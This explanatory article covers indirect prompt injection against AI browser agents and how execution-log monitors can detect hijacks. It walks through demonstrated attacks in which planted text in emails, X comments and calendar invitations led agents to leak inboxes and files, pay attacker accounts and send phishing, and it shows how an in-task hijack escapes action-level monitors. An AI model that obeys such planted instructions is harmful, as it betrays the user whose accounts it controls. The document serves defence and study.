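# Detecting hijacked AI browser agents from their execution logs

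## What is a hijacked browser agent, and what can a monitor see?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf, often inside the user's email, shopping and bank accounts. Examples include Google's Gemini in Chrome, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

A browser agent reads pages and emails, some of them written by strangers, and anyone who writes text the agent reads can try to give it orders. An instruction planted in this content is called an indirect prompt injection, and an agent that follows it instead of the user's request is hijacked. The attack requires no malware or browser flaw. The log records clicks, page visits and form entries made under the user's own login, and each of them may look ordinary.

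A monitor is a program or model that reads an agent's activity and decides whether to raise an alert or block an action. It relies mainly on the execution log, which records one agent session in order: the request, each action with its details, and what each action returned. Researchers also call this log a trace or trajectory.

### The agent loop

A browser agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers in text and stops. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes the loop as sensing, planning and acting. After the user types a request, the agent receives an observation, which may be the text and structure of a page, a screenshot, or both. A language model chooses the next action, the surrounding software carries it out in the browser, and the changed page becomes the next observation. The loop ends when the model returns no further action.

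OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lists the actions available in one such loop: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot. None of these is dangerous in itself, and an agent uses the same few actions to buy a T-shirt as to give someone else access to a mailbox.

The guide also lays down that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, whatever a page or an email may contain. The difficulty is that this rule reaches the model as text, alongside the text it is supposed to govern. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the arrangement: current agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST.)

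Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a command where a database expects data, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model offers no way to enforce such a guarantee, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both text. He therefore thinks the vulnerability may never be fully fixed, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can induce it to misuse.

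Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, put a number on the confusion. They took a simple task, such as rating the sentiment of a passage, and added a stray question, such as what one calls a group of crows. They placed the question among the instructions in one run and inside the passage in another. A model that keeps instructions and data apart should answer "murder" only when the question stands among the instructions. Their score is a proportion:

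separation score = (items answered as an instruction but not as data) ÷ (items answered as an instruction)

None of the models tested on a set of 9,160 items separated instructions from data well. Models can confuse the two even without an attacker. In one example, a simulated mail client was told only to summarise some emails, but it sent a reply because a harmless message about a team event asked the reader to confirm receipt.

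Those models are now old, and developers train newer ones to give priority to the user, but the weakness remains. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from the label that marks its source. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to fix this by changing the model's architecture. Ordinary models represent a word the same way whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the numerical representation of the data, and its models separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training.

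It is harder to say how often a planted instruction works on a current model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply between models. This shows that all 13 can be hijacked with enough effort, but not how often hijacking happens in ordinary browsing.

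### Hijacks and other failures

In a hijack, someone who is neither the user nor the AI misleads the model, which is how OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack. An agent can also do harm without a third party. Anthropic (2026), in a letter to CAISI, imagines an agent told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. It deletes both sets, but the user meant only that person's emails from the last month. In another example, an agent without email access finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Nobody planted malicious instructions in either case, and both agents stayed within their permissions. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the letter answers, also lists attacks through hostile data separately from misbehavior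 by uncompromised models, and puts models with deliberate backdoors in a separate category.

Distinguishing a hijack from a mistake is harder for a monitor than for a standards body, because a hijack is defined by what caused an action, and a list of actions doesn't record causes. An agent that misreads an account number leaves the same kind of log entry as one that uses a number planted by an attacker. To tell them apart, the monitor needs the text the agent read before it acted.

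That text alone does not show that an agent was hijacked, since agents often resist. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites results from WASP, an earlier test of web agents, in which injections diverted the agents in 17 to 86 percent of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16 percent. An agent that reads a planted instruction and carries on with its user's task is not hijacked. AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic logs, therefore labels resisted injections separately.

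### The plumber's invoice

Take an invented case. A user asks a browser agent to pay the plumber's invoice that came by email. The invoice is for £240, payable to an account ending in 4471. (An agent that follows OpenAI's guide would stop before the last click and ask the user to confirm the payment; the logs here leave that stop out.)

In the honest session, the agent reads the invoice and pays it.

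| Step | Action | Details | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open page | The user's mailbox | List of messages |
| 2 | Click | The plumber's message | Invoice: £240, account ending 4471 |
| 3 | Open page | The user's bank | Payment form |
| 4 | Type | £240, account ending 4471 | Completed form |
| 5 | Click | "Pay" | Payment confirmed |

In hijack A, the message also contains a planted instruction, and the agent carries the user's mail to an unfamiliar site.

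| Step | Action | Details | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open page | The user's mailbox | List of messages |
| 2 | Click | The plumber's message | Invoice, with planted text |
| 3 | Click | Other messages in the mailbox | Text of those messages |
| 4 | Open page | A site the user has never visited | Empty form |
| 5 | Type | Text of the user's messages | Completed form |
| 6 | Click | "Submit" | Form accepted |

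In hijack B, the planted text supplies a different account number, and the agent pays into that account.

| Step | Action | Details | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open page | The user's mailbox | List of messages |
| 2 | Click | The plumber's message | Invoice, with planted text: account ending 9038 |
| 3 | Open page | The user's bank | Payment form |
| 4 | Type | £240, account ending 9038 | Completed form |
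| 5 | Click | "Pay" | Payment confirmed |

In Hijack A, the agent departs from the user's task at step 3, and a reader who has the user's request can see this. The agent might later go back and pay the plumber, so the user would find the bill settled, but the visit to the strange site would still be in the log.

Hijack B contains the same actions as the honest session, on the same sites, in the same order and for the same amount. The two logs are identical if they record only each action's type and site, and full logs differ only in the planted text and four digits of the account number. Whether those digits are wrong depends on which account belongs to the plumber, a fact from outside the session. Pinjari and Saint-Germain similarly note that forwarding a document may be routine or theft, depending on whether the user knows the recipient, so they supply the user's contacts with every log.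 A contact list would help less with a plumber the user has hired for the first time, because neither account number would be on it.

A legitimate session that resembles an attack is called a hard negative. For example, a session will resemble hijack B if the plumber really has changed banks and writes to give the new account number. A monitor that catches hijack B by treating every new account number as suspicious will stop this legitimate payment too.

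### Four places to look

A monitor can examine the page, the proposed action, the whole session or the model's written reasoning. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome checks pages and actions separately. While the main model is still planning, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions and prevents actions based on content it flags. In the example, the planted text appears at step 2 of both hijacks, so a page check could catch hijack B, while a check of the action sequence could not. The page check cannot establish whether the agent would have obeyed the text.

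Google sends each proposed action to a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, after planning and before execution. The critic approves or vetoes the action according to whether it serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so that planted text cannot reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context. It should catch hijack A easily, since paying a plumber does not require typing private mail into a stranger's form. To stop hijack B, it would have to reject a payment that the user did request. Even if the metadata include the account number, the critic has no invoice to compare it with.

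A monitor with the whole session can compare each step with everything that came before it. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a detector of this kind, built on the premise that a successful hijack begins harmlessly, then includes an observation with planted text, and then drifts away from the user's task. Hijack A follows this pattern, but Hijack B has only the harmless opening and the planted text, and its steps never leave the task. Chrome also shows the user a work log while the agent runs, so the user can monitor the agent there.

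A monitor can read the model's reasoning if the agent writes down a reason before each action, as the agents in AgentDrift and DriftNet do. In hijack B, the note at step 4 might include the fact that the message gave a second account number, which the action does not reveal. But it might equally refer only to "the account number in the email", which would also fit the honest session. The notes are useful evidence but not an independent check, because the model writes them after reading the planted text.

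Some researchers also examine the numerical activations inside the model. Ordinary execution logs do not contain these activations, and outsiders cannot access them in a closed model.

### Before the action or after the session

Inline monitoring checks an action before the browser carries it out, while an audit examines a finished session. Chrome's critic works inline. In hijack B, a veto at step 5 would save the £240, whereas an audit would come too late to prevent the loss. But an inline monitor has less evidence to work with. When the agent proposes to open the strange site in hijack A, it hasn't yet typed any mail into it, and the visit might be a mistake. A false alarm is also more disruptive inline because it interrupts a user's legitimate task, while in an audit it takes up a reviewer's time.

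DriftNet can read a finished log or run alongside the agent, but it cannot block an action. It needs no control over the agent and no access to the model's internals, so it can work on any agent whose actions are logged. Pinjari and Saint-Germain designed its output to help operators clean up after an attack. It marks the step at which the planted text entered and the later steps that served the attacker, so an operator knows what to reverse and which source to distrust. *AgentTracer* (2026) extends the audit beyond a single session. Its test places attacks in a pool of logs from five months of agent activity, and the system succeeds only if it identifies the exact line at which the injection entered.

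### How to score a monitor

Suppose that a monitor reads 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are hijacked. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of hijacked sessions that the monitor flags: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5 percent.
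- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 90 of 135, or about 67 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all sessions that are hijacked: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.

Recall uses only the table's row of hijacked sessions, and the false positive rate uses only the row of legitimate ones, so adding more legitimate sessions of the same kind changes neither. Precision uses both rows, and it falls as hijacks become rarer. In AgentDrift, 5,536 of the 12,536 logs are hijacked. This base rate of 44 percent reflects how the dataset was built and is not an estimate of how common hijacks are in real traffic.

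The scores also depend on what counts as an error. Pinjari and Saint-Germain count an injection that the agent resisted as a negative, so a monitor that flags it has made a false positive, whereas a page classifier that raised the same alert would have found a real attack. Figures for the two kinds of monitor are not comparable unless the reader knows which rule the testers applied.

Many monitors return a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a session raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more hijacks but also flags more legitimate sessions. AUROC describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random hijacked session scores higher than a random legitimate one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sessions in the table form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the hijacked session has the higher score in 85,500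 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.95.

AUROC does not account for the base rate, so a high value doesn't show how many alerts would be correct. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's review of detectors that read a model's internal activations cites probes with an AUROC above 0.90 across eight models. It also cites a study warning that near-perfect values can come from incidental patterns in the test data, even when the detector isn't picking up malicious content.

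## Why do ordinary security tools miss a hijacked agent?

Most computers and company networks run software that checks programs, files, connections and logins and raises security alerts. But a hijacked browser agent can do a great deal of damage without anything unusual appearing in any of these. Vendors and security researchers have demonstrated several such hijacks on real products, and we can work out from their accounts what would have been visible to each kind of tool.

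### Four demonstrations

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's browser. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads an email in the inbox that contains a planted instruction, and it sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

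A log of this session would show the agent opening the mailbox, opening the latest unread message, writing an email and sending it. Drafting a reply takes much the same steps on the same site, and most people have written to their boss before. The clearest sign of the hijack is the text of the email, and only a reader who knows what the user asked for would recognise it as one.

OpenAI found this attack using a model trained to search for planted instructions that work. It then trained a new version of the agent's model to resist the attacks it had found, released that version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, a commentary from a company that sells security software for AI agents, reports that the updated agent detected the planted email in the same scenario. This is weak evidence about other attacks, since OpenAI had trained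 the model on this kind. Like David C, OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

The same security company attacked Atlas from outside and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, a user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, where the researchers had planted a comment. The agent ended up in the user's WhatsApp account and sent every contact a phishing message (one meant to trick the recipient). A log of the session, reconstructed from the researchers' description, would look roughly like this:

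| Step | Action | Details | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open page | A thread on X | Posts and comments, with planted text |
| 2 | Open page | A site the user has never visited | Page with planted text |
| 3 | Open page | WhatsApp Web | The user's contacts and chats |
| 4 | Type, press Enter | A message to the first contact | Message sent |
| 5 onwards | Type, press Enter | The same message to each other contact | Messages sent |

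Step 2 looks harmless because signing up for a newsletter often means visiting a new site. Step 3 looks suspicious because no newsletter requires the user's WhatsApp contacts. As with hijack A in the plumber example, a monitor that has both the request and the log has a good chance of detecting the hijack. In a second demonstration, a similar request led Atlas to Amazon, where it placed an order on the user's account for delivery to the attackers' address.

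Zenity Labs reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged them on 17 February. The researchers write that there is no patch, because an agent's job is to read content and act on it. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports OpenAI's reply that updates earlier in the year had strengthened Atlas, and that the same protections now cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Both statements can be true if the updates make an attack less likely to work but still possible.

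OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, four days after the Black Hat talk, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The talk did not cause the retirement, which MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) had reported a month earlier. Atlas users still have a browser agent, because OpenAI moved the agent functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

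The third case concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Zenity (2026) disclosed in March that a calendar invitation could hijack Comet's agent when the user asked it to do a routine task, such as accepting the meeting. The agent opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to an address the attackers controlled, while giving the user the expected answer about the meeting. In a second version, the agent took passwords from the user's 1Password account. Both versions ran inside legitimate sessions.

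Zenity reports that the theft of files took less than a minute and that Comet produced internal safety warnings during the attack, but only after the files had left the machine. Perplexity fixed the flaw before the disclosure, and TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks* reports that the agent can no longer open local files. A log of the original attack would have shown the agent opening addresses on the user's disk and then an unfamiliar address on the internet, neither of which is needed to accept a meeting.

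SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covers a fourth target, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. When a user asks for a summary of recent emails and one of them contains planted text, the agent sends the contents of the inbox to the attackers' server. The researchers also used the extension to take over Slack and X accounts. They started a sign-in or password reset themselves, and the agent passed them the verification codes emailed to the user. A log would show the agent opening messages, which a summary requires, and for the account takeovers it would also show codes leaving the mailbox. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", a label companies generally give to reports that need no immediate fix.

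The researchers tested products from five companies, and SC Media reports that only Google patched everything they found. The other four replied that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing. Part of the disagreement is about whether these are flaws at all. In an abstract for a LABScon talk, the researchers themselves call the capabilities they exploited "design choices, not vulnerabilities".

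All four cases are demonstrations by people who chose the target, the task and the planted text, and who published what worked. Like CAISI's competition, they show that hijacks are possible but not how often they happen.

### Programs, files and network traffic

Antivirus software compares files and running programs with known malware and watches for suspicious behaviour, such as a program encrypting every document on a disk. It would have had very little to examine in the WhatsApp case. The only program involved was the browser, which the user had installed deliberately. Antivirus software can scan a web page for malicious code, but the attackers supplied only text asking for a message to be sent. Zenity likewise notes that the attack on Comet involved no malware and no suspicious download.

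Endpoint monitoring records which programs start on a machine, which files they open and which addresses they connect to. It raises an alert at odd combinations, such as a text document that launches a command-line tool. But these records mostly describe programs, and everything a browser agent does on the web happens inside one program, the browser. Signing up for a newsletter and messaging every contact differ in what the agent clicks and types on a page, but at the level of programs and connections, both look like ordinary browser traffic.

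Zenity says existing browser and endpoint controls were not designed to detect these attacks. It has a commercial interest in this claim, which it bases on the controls' design rather than on tests of named products. Zenity's own product also runs on the endpoint. If that product works as advertised, the attacks can be detected there, and older tools miss them because they do not record the agent's request and actions.

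Network filters block addresses on lists of malicious sites, and some also block whole categories of sites or recently registered names. Because almost all web traffic is encrypted, a filter can normally read the name of a site and measure the amount of data exchanged, but cannot read the content. In the WhatsApp session, it would detect connections to X, an unfamiliar site and WhatsApp. X and WhatsApp are well known, and the unfamiliar site would raise an alert only if somebody had already reported it or if the company treated every new site as suspicious, which would also block many legitimate newsletters.

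Some companies decrypt their employees' traffic to inspect it for confidential data. This would help with the Comet files, whose contents might match a rule for passwords or customer records. It would help less with WhatsApp, which encrypts each message from sender to recipient. Gulf News notes that the attack left this encryption intact. The agent didn't need to break it because it typed the messages at the user's end, before the app encrypted them.

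Inspection would not have caught the resignation letter either. A company's mail filter might scan for malware, bad links or customer data, but it would find none in the letter. The letter came from the employee's real account and went to a colleague.

### Logins

Login anomaly detection compares each sign-in with the user's history. It raises an alert if someone signs in from a new device, from a country the user has never visited, or after a series of wrong passwords. A hijacked browser agent usually doesn't need to sign in. When the user logged in, the site gave the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends with every later request as proof of identity. The agent works in the same browser, so its requests carry the same cookie and come from the same device and network address.

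Two-factor authentication fails to help for the same reason. It correctly confirms that the right person is logging in, but it doesn't check who chooses the agent's actions an hour later.

Services can also ask for fresh proof before a sensitive action, as many banks do before paying a new recipient. This could stop hijack B in the plumber example, but only if the user notices that the account number is wrong. The user asked for a £240 payment to a plumber, so a prompt to confirm a £240 payment would not surprise them.

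### The same-origin policy

Browsers have enforced the same-origin policy since the 1990s. It prevents scripts from one origin from reading pages from another. An origin is a combination of protocol, host and port. People can therefore safely keep a bank account or mailbox open in one tab while they visit an untrusted site in another, because that site's scripts can't read the other pages.

A browser agent can read one tab and type into another, unlike a script that belongs to one site, and it uses whatever accounts the user is logged into. Zenity Labs compares hijacking such an agent to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page causes the browser to send a request to a second site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookie, so the second site accepts the request as genuine. Many sites now defend against this by putting a secret value in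 their forms and refusing any request without it. The same-origin policy prevents the malicious page from reading the secret. But a hijacked agent opens the real form and fills it in, so its request includes the secret value.

Zenity concludes that the boundary stops working once an agent can read content from one source and act on another. The policy restricts scripts but has never restricted users, who copy text between sites all the time. An agent has the same freedom as the user because it would be of little use without it. To pay the plumber, it must copy an amount and an account number from the mailbox to the bank, so the unhijacked session crosses the boundary in the same place as hijack B.

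Extending the policy to agents would not deal with every case either. In the resignation letter example, the agent read the planted text and sent the letter within the user's mail account, so it never crossed from one site to another.

### Hijacks that leave conventional evidence

Several of the demonstrations would have left traces outside the agent's log. SC Media describes two that involve ordinary malware or something close to it, which antivirus and endpoint tools are designed to catch. In one, a calendar invitation led Comet to give the researchers control of an entire PC in about five seconds. In the other, Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser visited a site that ran malware in the background. In another attack from the same talk, Gemini in Chrome deleted a user's rented servers at Amazon Web Services, whose own records can show who deleted what.

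For each case, the table lists where an investigator might look and what innocent event could leave a similar trace. Both columns are inferences from the published accounts.

| What the hijacked agent did | Where a trace could appear | Innocent event with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sent local files to an unknown address (Comet) | Endpoint record of files opened; network record of a new destination | The user uploads documents to a new service |
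| Ran malware from a website (Edge) | Antivirus or endpoint alert about the malware | The user installs an unusual but legitimate program |
| Passed on sign-in codes (Claude in Chrome) | Slack's or X's record of a sign-in from a new device | The user buys a new phone |
| Deleted rented servers (Gemini in Chrome) | The hosting company's activity record | An engineer retires old servers |
| Ordered goods to a new address (Atlas) | Amazon's order history | The user sends a gift |
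| Messaged every contact (Atlas) | A burst of identical messages in WhatsApp | The user announces a new phone number |
| Sent a resignation letter (Atlas) | The sent-mail folder | The user resigns |

The sign-in code case is an exception to the point about logins, because the attackers signed in from their own machine and a service that watches for new devices could detect that. But they also supplied a correct verification code, which services normally accept as proof that a new device belongs to the user.

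Towards the bottom of the table, the evidence is more often in the services' own records than in security software. A user who opens the sent-mail folder will see the resignation letter, and the chief executive will see it too. Conventional tools miss the letter because nothing about it is technically abnormal, but a person who knows the user didn't intend to resign can spot the problem without a tool. Attacks are harder to detect when nobody has a reason to look at their effects, such as a copy of the inbox on someone else's server.

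Even a good trace, like a bare list of actions, does not record why an action happened. A record of the deleted servers would name the user's account whether the cause was a hijacked agent, a stolen password or a disgruntled employee. Attacks that stay within the user's task, like hijack B, leave the least evidence for these tools to find.

### Attacks outside demonstrations

Criminals are trying to hijack AI systems through web pages. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched data the company collects from the web and found planted instructions on live sites. Some were pranks or attempts to stop AI systems from copying a site's content. Others tried to make AI hiring software favour a candidate, to promote a phishing site that imitated a betting company, to start payments, to extract confidential information or to delete databases.

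Unit 42 ranks these attempts from low to critical severity by what the attacker wanted. It says defenders can't see well enough which techniques succeed to rank them any other way. A page containing instructions to delete a database is therefore rated critical, even if no agent has ever followed them.

The case that Unit 42 describes in most detail dates from December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments also contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews ads to approve the page. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported attack of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in actual use. An ad checker is also a simpler target than a browser agent, because it returns a verdict and doesn't act in anyone's accounts. The study describes injection as "actively weaponized",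 which fairly describes what people are publishing but doesn't establish that browser agents are obeying the injected instructions.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises separate studies that Google and the security company Forcepoint published in the same week of April 2026. Google examined a crawl of two to three billion pages a month and found that the malicious category of prompt injections grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though this is a relative increase and the number of pages could be small. Forcepoint found pages aimed at agents that can make payments, including one that specified a complete PayPal transaction. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

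Google reports that a simple search for typical prompt injection phrases mostly finds harmless research papers, teaching material and articles about the topic, so it had to filter the results further to isolate the malicious pages. Google also saw few advanced attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's inference that attackers are not yet using the published research at scale.

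Google's scan doesn't fully support that inference because it covered public, static pages such as blogs and forums, and left out social media. A crawler of public pages also can't access private mailboxes or calendars. The four demonstrations began with an email, a comment on X, a calendar invitation and another email, so the scan would have missed all of them. Attackers targeting a particular person would have good reason to use the same channels.

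More recent work suggests that some attackers have moved beyond isolated experiments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, researchers at the security company Zscaler documented two real campaigns. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages in search rankings, where agents were more likely to find them.

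None of these studies gives a rate of successful hijacks, and no reliable rate is known. To calculate one, we would need to know how many agent sessions encountered a planted instruction and in how many of them the agent obeyed. Searching the web for planted text yields neither number. The companies that run the agents could collect these numbers more easily. OpenAI writes that it looks for attacks across its services, but its post gives no count. There are few confirmed cases, either because successful hijacks are rare or because victims may not know about them. When a hijacked agent copies an inbox through a valid login, antivirus software, network filters and login monitors have very little to detect.

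## What must a log record to show that an agent was hijacked?

Because ordinary security tools show so little, an investigator depends on the agent's own execution log. The investigator has to obtain that log, and what they can prove from it depends on which fields it contains.

### The fields of a log

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser action in three parts: an operation such as a click, an optional argument such as the text typed, and an optional page element such as a button. A fuller log also records the circumstances of the action. The table applies each field to the plumber's invoice.

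| Field | Question it helps to answer | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What did the user want? | One bill paid |
| Address visited | Where did the agent go? | The unfamiliar site in hijack A |
| Element clicked | What did it press? | "Pay" or "Submit" |
| Text entered | What did it send or change? | The account ending 9038 in hijack B |
| Page content or screenshot | What had it read? | The planted text |
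| Stated reasoning | What reason did the model give? | Perhaps a mention of a second account number |
| Time | What came first, and which entries in other logs match? | The agent read the message before it paid |
| Account used | Whose authority did it use? | The user's own bank login |

If a log records only operations, all three sessions end with the agent opening a page, filling in a form and submitting it. Recording addresses as well would distinguish hijack A from the other two. Recording the typed text would show that the two payments went to different accounts, but not where either account number came from.

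Only the page content shows that an agent was hijacked. In hijack B, the planted text in the saved message is strong evidence, though the agent might conceivably have picked the wrong number by mistake. An investigator can test whether the text caused the choice by removing it from the saved message and running the agent again, a technique *AgentTracer* lists among existing tracing methods. The test's weakness is that removing legitimate text can also change the outcome. Without the invoice, for example, the agent would not have paid anyone.

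The log must keep the content the agent received, since an attacker can edit a page after the attack. A screenshot may omit text that the agent read in the page's code, and the code may omit words inside an image. Recording where each passage came from also helps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, treats injection as a problem of tracking which information influenced which action, and argues that the record should distinguish the user's intent from untrusted content.

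### Who holds the log

No single party necessarily has all these fields. Products differ, but the usual division is roughly this:

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's maker | The request, what the agent read, its actions and any stated reasoning | Outside facts, such as the plumber's real account number |
| The browser | Addresses and times | The request and reasoning, if another company makes the agent |
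| The employer | Device and network records, and any logs the maker exports | What the agent read |
| The visited website | Its own pages, the form entries it received and the account used | The request, and what the agent read elsewhere |

In hijack B, the mail provider has the planted text and the bank has a record of the payment, but neither can connect the two. The agent's maker usually can, because the model runs on its servers and the request and page content pass through them. However, the maker may not keep this material, or may keep it only for a limited time.

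An employer may get very little of this information. In July 2026, OpenAI's help page for business customers, *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, still stated that Atlas supplied no logs to OpenAI's compliance system and did not connect to companies' security monitoring tools. Agent activity might also fall outside a company's retention and deletion rules, and employees could clear their own browsing data. A company investigating a hijack of Atlas would have had to ask OpenAI or examine the employee's computer.

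OpenAI offers more records for ChatGPT itself. Its *Compliance API documentation* describes logs that large companies and universities can download into their own security tools, including conversation messages and sign-in records. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so customers that want a longer history have to download them continuously. An investigator could find the user's request in the conversation messages, but the customer would still need to check whether the logs include each page the agent read and each click it made.

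### Telling the agent from the user

Even a complete record of a website's traffic may not show whether a person or an agent made a request. An agent in the user's own browser shares the user's cookie and network address, and may also use the same browser name. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) says that Amazon's core complaint in its legal dispute with Perplexity is that Perplexity's browser, Comet, identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

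Employers also have difficulty telling what people did from what agents did. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, suggests that security teams ask whether their logs separate the two.

A website can look for other signs. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test site on which seven browser agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. The site collected technical details of each browser, such as screen size and fonts, and recorded how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each click target, while people's moved continuously. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that pressed keys did so much faster and more regularly than people.

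The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise each agent and to tell agents from humans. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Technical details alone gave 0.82, and behaviour alone gave more than 0.99. On tasks left out of training, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but combining the two still gave at least 0.93.

A website can often recognise current agents, at least the seven in the study. However, students are a narrow sample of human users, and future agents may behave more like people. Detection can also be slow. The score based on behaviour took about three minutes to level off, and most of the agents had finished their tasks by then. Combining behaviour with the technical details cut this to about one minute. Common defences do much worse. Cloudflare's free blocking tools fully stopped only one of the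 seven agents, Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots.

None of this would expose a hijack, because the classifier identifies which software typed an account number, not why it chose that number, and an agent presumably types 9038 the same way it types 4471.

### Signed requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a more direct way to identify agents: its Web Bot Auth group wants them to sign their requests. Under the draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the company behind an agent holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website then fetches the public key and checks the signature, which an impostor without the private key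 could not have produced.

This would improve a website's log. If the browser signed the agent's requests but not the user's own clicks, a bank could record that a particular company's agent had submitted a payment. But a hijacked agent still has access to its signing key, so the payment in hijack B would carry a valid signature. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show whether the agent is benign or the request is authorised, and they leave delegation by a user out of the standard.

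The signature is also weak evidence of what the agent sent. A signer can comply with the draft by signing little more than the site's name. The signature doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a digest of them (a short value computed from the contents, which changes if they change). A bank that wanted proof of the account number entered in a form would need agents to add this digest.

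Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet and two open-source agents among those that did not take part. Google had begun signing some of its agents' requests by May 2026, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advised websites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as network addresses. Meunier and Major point out that a missing signature proves nothing, since most web requests have none.

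Other proposals try to connect the agent to the person it acts for. Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity published one in November 2026. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* illustrates the problem using the example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop cannot prove who authorised it because it dealt only with Ezra. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) mentions that the IETF has also held an exploratory session on tracing delegation. A record of delegation could show that the user let the agent make payments. To show that the user wanted the payment in the invoice example, the record would have to include the account number the user had approved, but the user never stated one.

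### How AgentTracer works

*AgentTracer* is designed for an investigator who has the agent's full log and knows that something went wrong. It takes the log and one anomalous event, such as the deletion of a file. The log must contain the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and its tool calls (commands that the model sends to other software) with their results. The system then works backwards in five steps.

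1. It finds the tool call that matches the anomalous event and cuts out the part of the log between that call and the user request before it. If several calls match, it begins with the most recent.
2. It builds a graph of what led to what. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and extracts what prompted each decision, which operation the agent intended and what the operation was meant to produce. The system keeps only decisions that match a successful tool call in the log.
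3. It works out what the user authorised. Requests leave a lot unsaid, so it adds general knowledge about 11 kinds of operation. For example, an agent may need to find and read a file before sending it.
4. It compares each step with this authorisation and marks it as misaligned if the operation, its target or one of its conditions (such as an amount) conflicts with what the user allowed.
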